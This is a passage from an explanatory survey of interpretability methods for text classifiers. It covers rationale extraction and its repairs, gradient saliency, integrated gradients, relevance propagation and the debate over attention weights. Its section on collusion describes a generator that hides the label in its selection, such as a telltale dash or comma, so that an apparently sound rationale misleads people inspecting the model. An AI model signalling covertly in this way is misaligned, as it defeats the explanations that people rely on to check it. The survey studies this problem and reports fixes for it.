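| Generator, dependent marks | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All the models selected about 13 or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. In a separate run on all aspects together, predictions from a small part of the text were nearly as accurate as the best encoder's predictions from the full text.

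Precision here measures plausibility, because it compares the selection with what people marked. It is rather lenient, since "the" counts as correct if it comes from a sentence about appearance. If an encoder predicted the appearance rating from the sentence about smell, a faithful rationale would select that sentence and get a precision of zero. The de-correlated training data made this less likely by making smell a poor guide to appearance.

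Lei and colleagues did not use the human marks in training, and the encoder received only the selected words. The result therefore still shows that, on this data, the encoder predicted the appearance rating mostly from text about appearance. The comparison with attention is less fair, because the attention model used the whole review and Lei and colleagues then kept only the highest-weighted words.

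Their second test, which used no human rationales, was to rank 20 candidate questions from AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, by their similarity to a given question. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if the similar questions always come first. The full question body gave 53.0. The dependent version scored 54.6 with 11.6% of the words and 55.6 with 32.8%, while the independent version scored 53.6 and 52.6 in its two reported runs. The title alone gave 60.0. The gains over the full body are small, but they suggest that the generator discarded more noise than content. Some rationales consisted of error messages, which help identify similar questions but don't usually appear in titles.

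### What the design guarantees

Unlike a LIME heat map, a rationale guarantees that the encoder saw no other words in the text. If the hospital's letter sorter worked this way and gave "Ward 6" as its rationale, the hospital would know that the encoder had made its prediction without seeing the patient's symptoms.

Rationale extraction guarantees that the encoder received only the selected words, but it doesn't show how the encoder used them. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) make this point in *Why do you think that?* about a model that predicts from a single sentence. That sentence is the model's only evidence from the document, but the model may have used only part of it. If the rationale is "not good", the encoder may have responded to both words or only to "not".

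The design also doesn't explain why the generator chose those words. The generator processes the whole text and has over 320,000 weights, about as many as the encoder, so it is a black box too. Unselected words can't reach the encoder, but they can affect which words the generator selects, and the selection can itself reveal the answer. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore goes too far in repeating the claim that any unselected part of the input is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction.

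### How the two networks can collude

Liu and colleagues give an example that they call cherry-picked. A reviewer complains that "stale cereal grains dominate" the smell of a beer. The model correctly predicts a negative rating for smell, but the rationale it selects is a single "-".

This can happen if the generator selects a dash in negative reviews and avoids dashes in positive ones. The encoder then only has to check for a dash. In effect, the generator has classified the review using the full text and signalled the result through its selection. Researchers call this collusion, though it requires only a loss function that rewards any selection from which the encoder can predict the rating correctly. The length penalty doesn't prevent it. With the values used above, selecting an isolated dash adds 0.0015 to the loss, half as much as selecting a six-word phrase.

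A reader can at least see that a dash is a poor rationale. A generator could also select a sensible phrase about the smell and include the comma after it only when the review is negative. The rationale would then look fine and have high precision, but the comma would still encode the label.

Collusion can start by accident. Early in training, the selections are close to random, and dashes may by chance appear slightly more often in selections from negative reviews. The encoder learns to associate dashes with low ratings, which reduces the loss when the generator selects a dash in a negative review, so the generator does it more often. The two networks can also get stuck on a selection that is merely poor. The encoder can't learn to use words it never receives, and selecting words the encoder can't use doesn't reduce the generator's loss.

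Liu and colleagues tested whether training could recover from a poor starting point. In one experiment, they first trained the encoder only on the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained both networks to predict smell or palate. The 2016 method hardly worked for palate. In another experiment, they first trained the generator to select the first word of a text if the label was positive and to leave it out if the label was negative. The 2016 method then failed to find the text that people had marked. These experiments show that a bad selection can persist, but they don't measure how often one arises in ordinary training.

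Liu and colleagues trained the 2016 model in the normal way to judge whether hotel reviews were positive about location, service or cleanliness, with a separate encoder for each. They then gave the encoders full reviews. Although the encoders predicted well from rationales, the one for cleanliness classified every full review as negative, and the one for service identified only 1% of the positive ones. This is some evidence of collusion, but it isn't proof, since an encoder trained on about a tenth of each review may do badly on full reviews for other reasons. However, the encoder for location was also trained on about a tenth of each review, and it identified 66% of the positive ones.

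Liu and colleagues also replaced the recurrent networks with BERT, a larger network already trained on a lot of text. The 2016 method then predicted 92.1% of the labels for beer appearance correctly, but only 22.1% of the words it selected were ones that people had marked. The reported precision and recall imply that people had marked about 18% of all words, so selecting words at random would have been almost as precise. The encoder may have been using sentences about other aspects, or the selection itself may have encoded the label, but we can't determine which from the scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that large pretrained networks make the problem worse because they can recognise very small deviations in the selected text.

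The method did even worse on tasks that require finding evidence. Glockner and colleagues tabulate its results on datasets from ERASER, a benchmark with human-marked rationales. In FEVER, a model decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. Token F1 combines precision and recall for individual words, measured against the human rationales, and 100 means a perfect match.

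| Dataset | Rationales in training | Prediction score | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | no | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| FEVER | yes | 71.9 | 23.4 |
| MultiRC | no | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| MultiRC | yes | 65.5 | 45.6 |
| Movie reviews | no | 92.0 | 32.2 |
| Movie reviews | yes | 91.4 | 28.5 |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 33.2 on FEVER and 36.3 on MultiRC, so the models had learned something. What they learned evidently didn't depend on the evidence that people had marked, because training on human rationales raised the overlap with those rationales a good deal but left the predictions almost unchanged. The models may have learned from the claims themselves, since Glockner and colleagues cite earlier work that found certain phrases in FEVER's claims to be strongly associated with one of the labels.

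### A selection with a usable gradient

Some of the later work deals only with the noisy training signal. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the random choice between 0 and 1 with a random number that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also lie in between. For each word, the generator computes two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. A number $u$ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 then determines the mark:

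$$k = \bigl(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\bigr)^{1/a}, \qquad z = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; 1.2k - 0.1)\bigr)$$

The second formula stretches $k$ to the range from -0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, about 16% of the marks are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1. For the rest, which lie in between, a small change to $a$ or $b$ changes the mark slightly, so the generator gets an ordinary gradient and doesn't need REINFORCE.

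The probability of a zero also has an exact formula, so training can calculate the expected length of the rationale and adjust the penalty until that length reaches a chosen target. On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for their reimplementation of the 2016 method. Both methods selected the same amount of text.

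This doesn't address collusion, because the loss still rewards any selection the encoder can decode. It may even make collusion slightly easier. When a mark lies between 0 and 1, the encoder receives the word's vector multiplied by that fraction, which the generator computed from the whole text.

### Checking the text that was left out

In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, adding a third network trained to predict the label from the words the generator did not select. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, describe this as an adversarial game in which the generator is trained to make the third network fail. If the generator selects only a dash, the complaint about stale cereal remains in the unselected text, and the third network can easily predict the label. The generator does better by including the complaint in the rationale.

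However, this only ensures that the rationale includes the useful text. Liu and colleagues object that it doesn't keep noise out, so a rationale could contain both the complaint and a telltale dash. They also point out that the third network trains from scratch alongside the other two, so their errors can affect it.

In 2020, Chang and colleagues published an approach called invariance, which deals with shortcuts in the data rather than codes that develop during training. It looks for text whose relation to the label is the same across different groups of examples, called environments. If the smell of a beer predicts the appearance rating well in one group of reviews and badly in another, a sentence about the smell is a poor rationale for that rating.

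Huang and colleagues train the encoder to treat the rationale and the full text alike. They run it on both and penalise differences in the mean, spread and shape of the distributions of its internal features. They also train a separate classifier on full texts and teach the encoder to reproduce its probabilities. An encoder that only looks for dashes should do badly at both tasks. Their encoder performed about as well on full reviews as on rationales (F1 of 91.7 and 90.3 for appearance).

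They compared all four methods on beer reviews, with 16 to 18% of the words selected. The scores are F1 for overlap with the human marks:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| Third network | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| Invariance | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| Distribution matching | 56.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |

The third network made little difference here, and it did worse than the 2016 method in three of the six comparisons with shorter or longer rationales. Invariance and distribution matching did much better, especially for appearance. But Huang and colleagues copied the first three rows from the invariance paper, and their own generator receives the correct label as an input. It therefore selects text to justify a given answer, which is not quite the same as explaining a prediction.

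The 2016 method's score of 12.3 is not fixed either. Liu and colleagues quote an F1 of 72.8 for the same method on the same aspect, from a set-up in which it selected one whole sentence per review. A new method's lead over "the 2016 model" therefore depends a lot on who ran the 2016 model and how.

### Breaking the feedback between the networks

Collusion develops because the generator and the encoder adapt to each other, so several researchers have prevented that adaptation. FRESH, by Jain and colleagues (2020), trains its parts separately. Glockner and colleagues describe it as using a dedicated explanation technique to find the rationale and an additional model to make the prediction. The selection therefore can't adapt to the second model, but it can still carry information about the label by accident if the explanation technique tends to highlight different kinds of words for different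 labels.

In a method called DAR, Liu and colleagues kept joint training but added a classifier that they first trained on full texts and then froze. The generator must select words from which both the encoder and the frozen classifier can predict the right label. Because the frozen classifier was never trained on rationales and can't change, it can't learn that a dash means "negative". With BERT networks, DAR raised the overlap with human rationales for beer appearance from an F1 of 20.5 to 72.8, while accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.9%. It also recovered from both of the deliberately bad starts. With the usual recurrent networks, it did better than the earlier methods on all six beer and hotel aspects.

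This is the strongest result among these repairs, but it again measures agreement with people. Liu and colleagues argue that faithfulness is already secured because the encoder receives only the rationale, so they can concentrate on plausibility. Their own example of the dash makes that argument hard to accept. The frozen classifier could also have learned a shortcut from the full texts, in which case the generator would select the shortcut. That would lower the F1, but it would help someone looking for errors in the model.

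Glockner and colleagues use a single BERT network, with no separate generator, to predict the label from each sentence of the document by itself, together with the claim or question. They weight each sentence's loss by the network's confidence in its prediction, so the network learns to be most confident about the sentences that lead to correct answers. The sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and that prediction becomes the output. Because the network handles each sentence separately, the rest of the document can't influence that prediction.

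On FEVER, this method scored 90.1 without any human rationales, compared with 90.2 for a standard BERT model that read the full text. On movie reviews, it scored 53.3, compared with 90.1 for the full-text model. Reviewers often praise the actors for several sentences before concluding that the film fails, and no sentence on its own shows which opinion is the reviewer's overall verdict.

MultiRC questions are written so that answering them takes at least two sentences, yet models that could use only one scored 65.2, close to the 67.3 of full-text BERT. When these models judged an answer correct, the sentence they had selected usually shared many words with it. Glockner and colleagues divided the test questions by how many of three single-sentence models had solved them. Full-text BERT scored 93.3 on the questions that all three had solved and 11.8 on those that none had. The comparison with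 single-sentence models therefore suggests that BERT was also matching words where it was supposed to combine facts.

However, the method can make bad selections. In one of three training runs on MultiRC, the model selected none of the sentences that people had marked, but it still judged 61.3% of the answers correctly.

Another option is to train on human rationales, but this seems to have taught one model to display sentences it didn't need. When Glockner and colleagues let their model select two sentences on MultiRC, it almost always selected only one, unless they trained it on human rationales. They looked at cases where that training had added a second sentence and the model judged the answer to be correct. In 96.8% of these cases, the original sentence alone was enough for the same prediction, while the added sentence alone was enough in only 51.3%.

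### Finding a rationale for a model that already exists

All these methods require training a special model, which is no use to someone who wants to explain a classifier already in service. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, apply the same requirements to a finished classifier with a method called MaRC. It gives each word a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's vector $x_i$ with the vector $b_i$ of a padding token, a filler that the classifier learned to ignore in training:

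$$\tilde{x}_i = \lambda_i x_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\, b_i$$

MaRC then adjusts the mask for each text by gradient descent. The classifier should give the class a high score on the masked text and a low score under the opposite mask, which hides the rationale and shows everything else. The second condition resembles Yu and colleagues' check on the leftover text. A further term in the objective keeps the mask small.

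To get phrases instead of scattered words, MaRC lets each word influence the mask values of its neighbours:

$$\lambda_j = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Bigr)$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ raises or lowers the mask around word $i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets how far this influence extends. A penalty favours large values of $\sigma_i$. Brinner and Zarrieß want to include neighbouring words because a reader needs the context even to see that there is no "not" before "good".

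MaRC never changes the classifier's weights, so the classifier can't learn a code. But MaRC lacks the 2016 design's guarantee that the prediction used only the selected words, because the classifier made its original prediction from the whole text. MaRC shows how the classifier responds to partly blanked texts, and like LIME it relies on the assumption that these responses are a good guide to how the classifier handles complete texts. It is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text for a BERT classifier.

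On movie reviews, MaRC matched human rationales better than the other post-hoc methods tested, with a token F1 of 47.3 against 43.6 for LIME. On a faithfulness test that removes the highest-scoring words, where a larger drop is better, the probability of the correct class fell by an average of 0.518 for MaRC, 0.496 for LIME and 0.728 for Shapley values. Brinner and Zarrieß consider the result for Shapley values unsurprising because the test closely resembles how that method calculates its scores. MaRC's penalty favouring long phrases made its rationales more like human highlighting but did not improve its result on the removal test. Without the penalty, the score for matching whole human-marked passages dropped from 16.3 to 9.1, while the average fall in probability was slightly larger, at 0.535.

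## Reading scores off the network itself: gradients, relevance and attention

LIME, SHAP and MaRC all run a classifier on altered copies of a text. Other methods need access to the inside of the network. One kind uses the procedure that calculates gradients during training to calculate how the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Another passes the output score back through the layers, and a third displays the attention weights that the network already computes.

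### Gradients

In 2015, Li and colleagues borrowed a method called gradient saliency from computer vision. If $e$ is the vector of an input word and $S_c(e)$ is the network's score for class $c$, a linear function approximates the score near $e$:

$$S_c(e) \approx w(e)^\top e + b, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The saliency of each number in the vector is the absolute value of its entry in $w(e)$. LIME also produces a linear approximation, but it does so by removing whole words, while the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, which usually don't turn the word into another word.

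Li and colleagues trained three recurrent networks on sentences and phrases from film reviews. For "I hate the movie", saliency was highest at "hate" in all three. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had high saliency only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive, so it must have relied on "I hate the movie" in the full sentence, although the heat map showed that clause as unimportant. Li and colleagues suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear cases.

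Their networks used 60 numbers per word, so a reader who wants one score per word has to combine 60 scores. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two ways to do this. The first is to take the length of the gradient vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's vector. The second is gradient times input:

$$\mathrm{Score}(w) = \left|\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

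Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector estimates how much the score would change if the vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same. The estimate is exact for a linear model, because its slope is constant. Many people keep the sign of this product instead of taking its absolute value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added. According to *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), this makes the scores less noisy.

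The invented classifier for "not good" shows how gradients relate to the earlier scores. Suppose a network computes its four probabilities with the formula

$$p = 0.5 - 0.1\,n + 0.4\,g - 0.7\,n g$$

where $n$ and $g$ are 1 if "not" and "good" are present, but can also take values in between. At $n = g = 1$, the gradient is -0.8 for "not" and -0.3 for "good". These are exactly the scores from deleting each word, because the formula is a straight line in each word when the other stays fixed. Real networks are rarely so simple, and the gradient can then differ a lot from the effect of deletion.

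### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the gradient fails to measure an input's contribution. Their network computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This simplifies to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, but the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. The zero gradient correctly reflects that going from 2 to 1.9 changes nothing, but it would be strange to conclude that $x$ contributed nothing, since the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

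Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a chosen baseline $x'$. It goes from the baseline to the input in a straight line and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For $\min(x, 1)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives an integrated gradient of 1. With more inputs, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

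A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually gave a result within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the right total and using more points if they don't.

The result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the score in the example is 0.5, and with a baseline of 1 it is 0. Each score is correct relative to its baseline, so an attribution from integrated gradients means little unless the baseline is known. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. For images they use a black picture. For text they set every word's vector to zero, which they admit doesn't correspond to any valid text.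 They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros represents a word with no importance.

This seems reasonable for the baseline, but the rest of the path is also a problem, because halfway along it every word has half its usual vector, and the network never processed such an input in training. Sundararajan and colleagues object that Shapley values require running the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be very unlike the training data, but for text, a similar objection applies to their own method.

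With the formula for "not good" and a baseline of no words, integrated gradients give +0.05 for "good" and -0.45 for "not", the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. For example, a network might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half because the output stays at 0 until both have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. They chose their method based on axioms, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

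Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on several networks, including one that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The scores were high for "how many" in questions that call for a number, which is a sensible rule, but also for "charles" in a question that calls for a yes or no, which looks like a shortcut. They acknowledge that their method doesn't describe how inputs interact or what logic the network follows. High scores for both "how" and "many", for example, wouldn't show whether the network depends on the two words together.

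### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's score for a class among the words of the input. It takes the score before its conversion to a probability and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Researchers had already used LRP on images when *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a text classifier.

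Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its value. If neuron $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the connection to neuron $j$ has the weight $w_{ij}$, then, leaving out two correction terms,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute +6 and -2 to a neuron, which therefore has the value 4. If the neuron's relevance is 2, the inputs receive +3 and -1, which add up to 2. Where a layer keeps only the largest of several values, that value receives all the relevance. A word's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the numbers in its vector. A positive score counts for the class and a negative one against it.

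Recurrent networks need one more rule because their gates multiply two values. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, assign all the relevance to the value that passes through the gate and none to the gate. They argue that the gate's effect is already counted, because the gate determines how much the value contributes to later layers and therefore how much relevance the value receives. But a word can also influence the prediction by opening or closing a gate for other words, and the rule assigns the word no relevance for this.

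"Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis" compares layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with squared gradients on a network that Li and colleagues had trained to sort film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. When the class to explain was "very negative", squared gradients were fairly high for words such as "thrilling", while LRP gave these words negative scores, meaning they counted as evidence against the class. Across the 2,210 test sentences, the words with the highest squared gradients for "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The words with the highest LRP scores included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall".

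This comparison makes gradients look worse than necessary, because squaring them removes their sign. A high squared gradient for "thrilling" means that the score is sensitive to the word, not that the word supports the class. Gradient times input can be negative, so it would have been a fairer comparison. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), it gives the same result as LRP if the network's only non-linear parts are ReLU and max pooling and LRP uses its basic rule without a stabilising term. The results are not the same in LSTMs, which contain gates.

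LRP helped explain some mistakes. The network classified "these are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future" as positive, and LRP marked "remember" and "future" as evidence against the class "very negative". This suggests the network did not account for how "avoid" changes the meaning of the sentence.

The 2016 experiment compared a neural network with a linear classifier at sorting posts from 20 Newsgroups into the twenty groups. The network got 80.2% right and the linear classifier got 80.1%. For the group about space, the network's most relevant words were "spacecraft" and "orbit". The linear classifier's top words included the names "pat" and "henry", and 79% of the occurrences of "henry" in the training data were in that group. Arras and colleagues concluded that the network was easier to explain because its top words made sense.

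For the linear classifier, LRP multiplies each word's weight by its value and adds a share of a constant, so the list accurately shows that the classifier relied on names. For the network, a sensible list is weaker evidence, because the network may have avoided the shortcut or LRP may have failed to show it. Telling which is true requires other tests, such as deleting the words or randomising the network's weights.

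LRP scores can depend on how the method treats constants, just as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. In the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the ReLU outputs 0 when $x$ is 2, so the whole output comes from the constant 1. The 2016 version of LRP passes a constant's share of the relevance on to the inputs, which gives $x$ a score of 1, while the default version from 2017 leaves that share with the constant, so $x$ gets a score of 0.

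| Method | Score of $x$ in $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | How fast the output changes if $x$ changes slightly |
| Gradient times input | 0 | How much of the output $x$ would account for if the slope at 2 applied all the way from 0 |
| LRP | 0 or 1 | How much of the output reaches $x$ when each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | How much of the change in output between the baseline and the input is due to $x$ |

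The gradient is useful for checking whether a small change to the input would alter the prediction. Explaining why the output is 1 rather than 0 requires a comparison with some other input, which integrated gradients provide.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are the easiest scores to get, since the network computes them for every prediction. They also add up to one, which makes them look like shares of responsibility. Yang and colleagues presented them in 2016 as insight into which words contribute to a decision, and many others did the same. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that this insight is incomplete, because in a recurrent network with attention a word can also influence the output through the recurrent state.

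Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, systematically tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They argued that if the weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They checked this on seven binary classification tasks, including some on film reviews and hospital records, and on question answering and inference between sentences. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with one layer of attention on top.

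They first ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the two rankings ordered about two in three pairs of words the same way. On posts about hockey and baseball, it averaged only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Attention's agreement with the effect of deleting each word was similarly low. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

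Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ may be lower for long texts because they contain many unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately.

The second part of "Attention is not Explanation" changed only the attention weights in the trained network. One method shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. The other searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. The difference between the original and new weights was measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 if no word has weight in both sets.

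For many texts, the search found weights almost as far from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, it moved most of the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling this review's attention weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output.

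Changing the attention weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged because the last layer scores a weighted average of the word states. If every state by itself would score about -4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, then any weighted average of them also scores about -4.6. An LSTM can produce such states because each one can carry information from the whole review.

Hospital records that indicated diabetes were an exception. A few words in them gave strong evidence of the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

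### Removing attention weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether attention weights show which word or sentence states matter to the layers after attention. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models included the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues and versions with a single attention layer over all the words. The models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

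They first removed a single weight from the hierarchical network, whose last attention layer covers sentences. On the Yahoo questions, removing the highest weight changed the prediction in 9.2% of cases, and removing a random one changed it in 1.8%. The highest weight was therefore more important than a random one, but the network usually made the same prediction without the sentence state that had received the most attention, even though the texts averaged only about six sentences. One reason may be that several sentences each contained enough evidence for the topic.

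They then removed attention weights one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Besides ranking the weights by size, they ranked them by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and by that gradient times the weight. Ranking by size usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by gradient. In every model whose word states included context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the size ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

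The test somewhat favours gradients because it measures what happens when a weight changes, which is what the gradient with respect to that weight estimates. Still, the result shows that attention often misses smaller sets of states that are enough to change the prediction.

The most informative comparison was between networks that mixed in different amounts of context. With a recurrent layer before attention, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large fraction of the words before the prediction changed. They had to remove far fewer with a layer that combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side, and the fewest with no mixing at all. Without mixing, attention also ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. But removing the mixing lowered accuracy. On Amazon reviews, the hierarchical network got 56.9% right with the recurrent layer and 51.2% without it.

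### Trained alternatives and a diagnostic test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention correlates poorly with other measures but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component that learned together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so their search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single probability and would be expected to succeed. They also had not shown that any network would produce such weights, and had noted that the attention component might be unlikely to do so.

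Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated some of the classification tasks with the same kind of LSTM. They first forced the network to give every word the same weight. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing and there was little point in asking whether it explained the predictions. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For some diabetes records, the attention weights already varied a lot between these networks, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

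Next, they trained a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities. The second rewards the new network for attention weights $\alpha_a$ that are far from the original $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward.

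This was possible, though harder than changing the weights by hand. The earlier method put all the attention on one word of a review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", while the trained network still spread it over several. But with $\lambda = 0.001$, the average divergence on IMDB reached 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and the F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network. A properly trained LSTM can therefore predict just as well with very different attention weights, which supports Jain and Wallace's main claim, at least for this task.

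Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the original weights contained anything that the alternatives lacked. They took a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours and had it average the results with attention weights fixed in advance. These are its F1 scores with weights from different sources, where SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
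|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to predictions. The diabetes result is less clear than it looks, because the alternative LSTM was itself worse at that task, with an F1 of 0.690.

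The test shows that the original weights tend to be high for informative words, but not that the LSTM needed them to be. On IMDB, the alternative LSTM predicted as well as the original even though its weights made the simple network's predictions worse, so it must have found the information in word states that already contained context. The original weights may also have helped the simple network for a reason unrelated to word importance. They come from a network that processed the whole text, so they could carry hints about the label, as the selections in rationale extraction can.

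### What the dispute settled

The experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nobody disputed that attention weights are part of the computation. But each weight applies to a state that already mixes in other words, and information about "waste" has spread to other states. Attention is therefore a better guide to the words in networks that mix in little context before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace found this, as did Serrano and Smith. The weight also doesn't show what the state contains, and a state that favours neither class adds nothing to the score however high its weight.

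The rest of the disagreement was largely about the meaning of "explanation". Jain and Wallace asked whether attention shows why the model made its prediction, which is a question of faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that others use "explanation" for a plausible account that need not be faithful. By that definition, a second account doesn't invalidate the first, and only experiments with people could show whether attention is convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter also said their results "should provide pause" to anyone who hopes to find the one faithful interpretation in attention weights.

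They also argued that attention provides *an* explanation and not *the* explanation. This is fair when a text contains several sufficient reasons, such as two sentences that each identify the topic, though Jain and Wallace would then want a model to highlight all of them. The argument is less convincing for "waste" and "was", because nobody would accept "was" as a reason for a bad review. An attention map doesn't show which of these cases applies.

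Researchers responded by trying to repair attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals to train it with guidance, to make more of the weights zero, and to account for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why people worried about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already existed. That seems a good question if the aim is to find the important input words, although saliency methods need testing too.

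### Attention in transformers

The 2019 experiments did not cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer has many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights called heads. In every layer, each word's vector takes in information from other words, so by the later layers it may contain information from the whole text. Mixed states are therefore at least as serious a problem as in an LSTM.

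*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, discusses transformers under the heading "Attention Is Not Enough". It treats the objection from 2019 as established: different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so the output doesn't determine the weights. It describes two methods as standard for transformers. One is a version of LRP that passes the class score back through the attention layers and all the others. The other, attention rollout, combines the weights of all $L$ layers by multiplying matrices:

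$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

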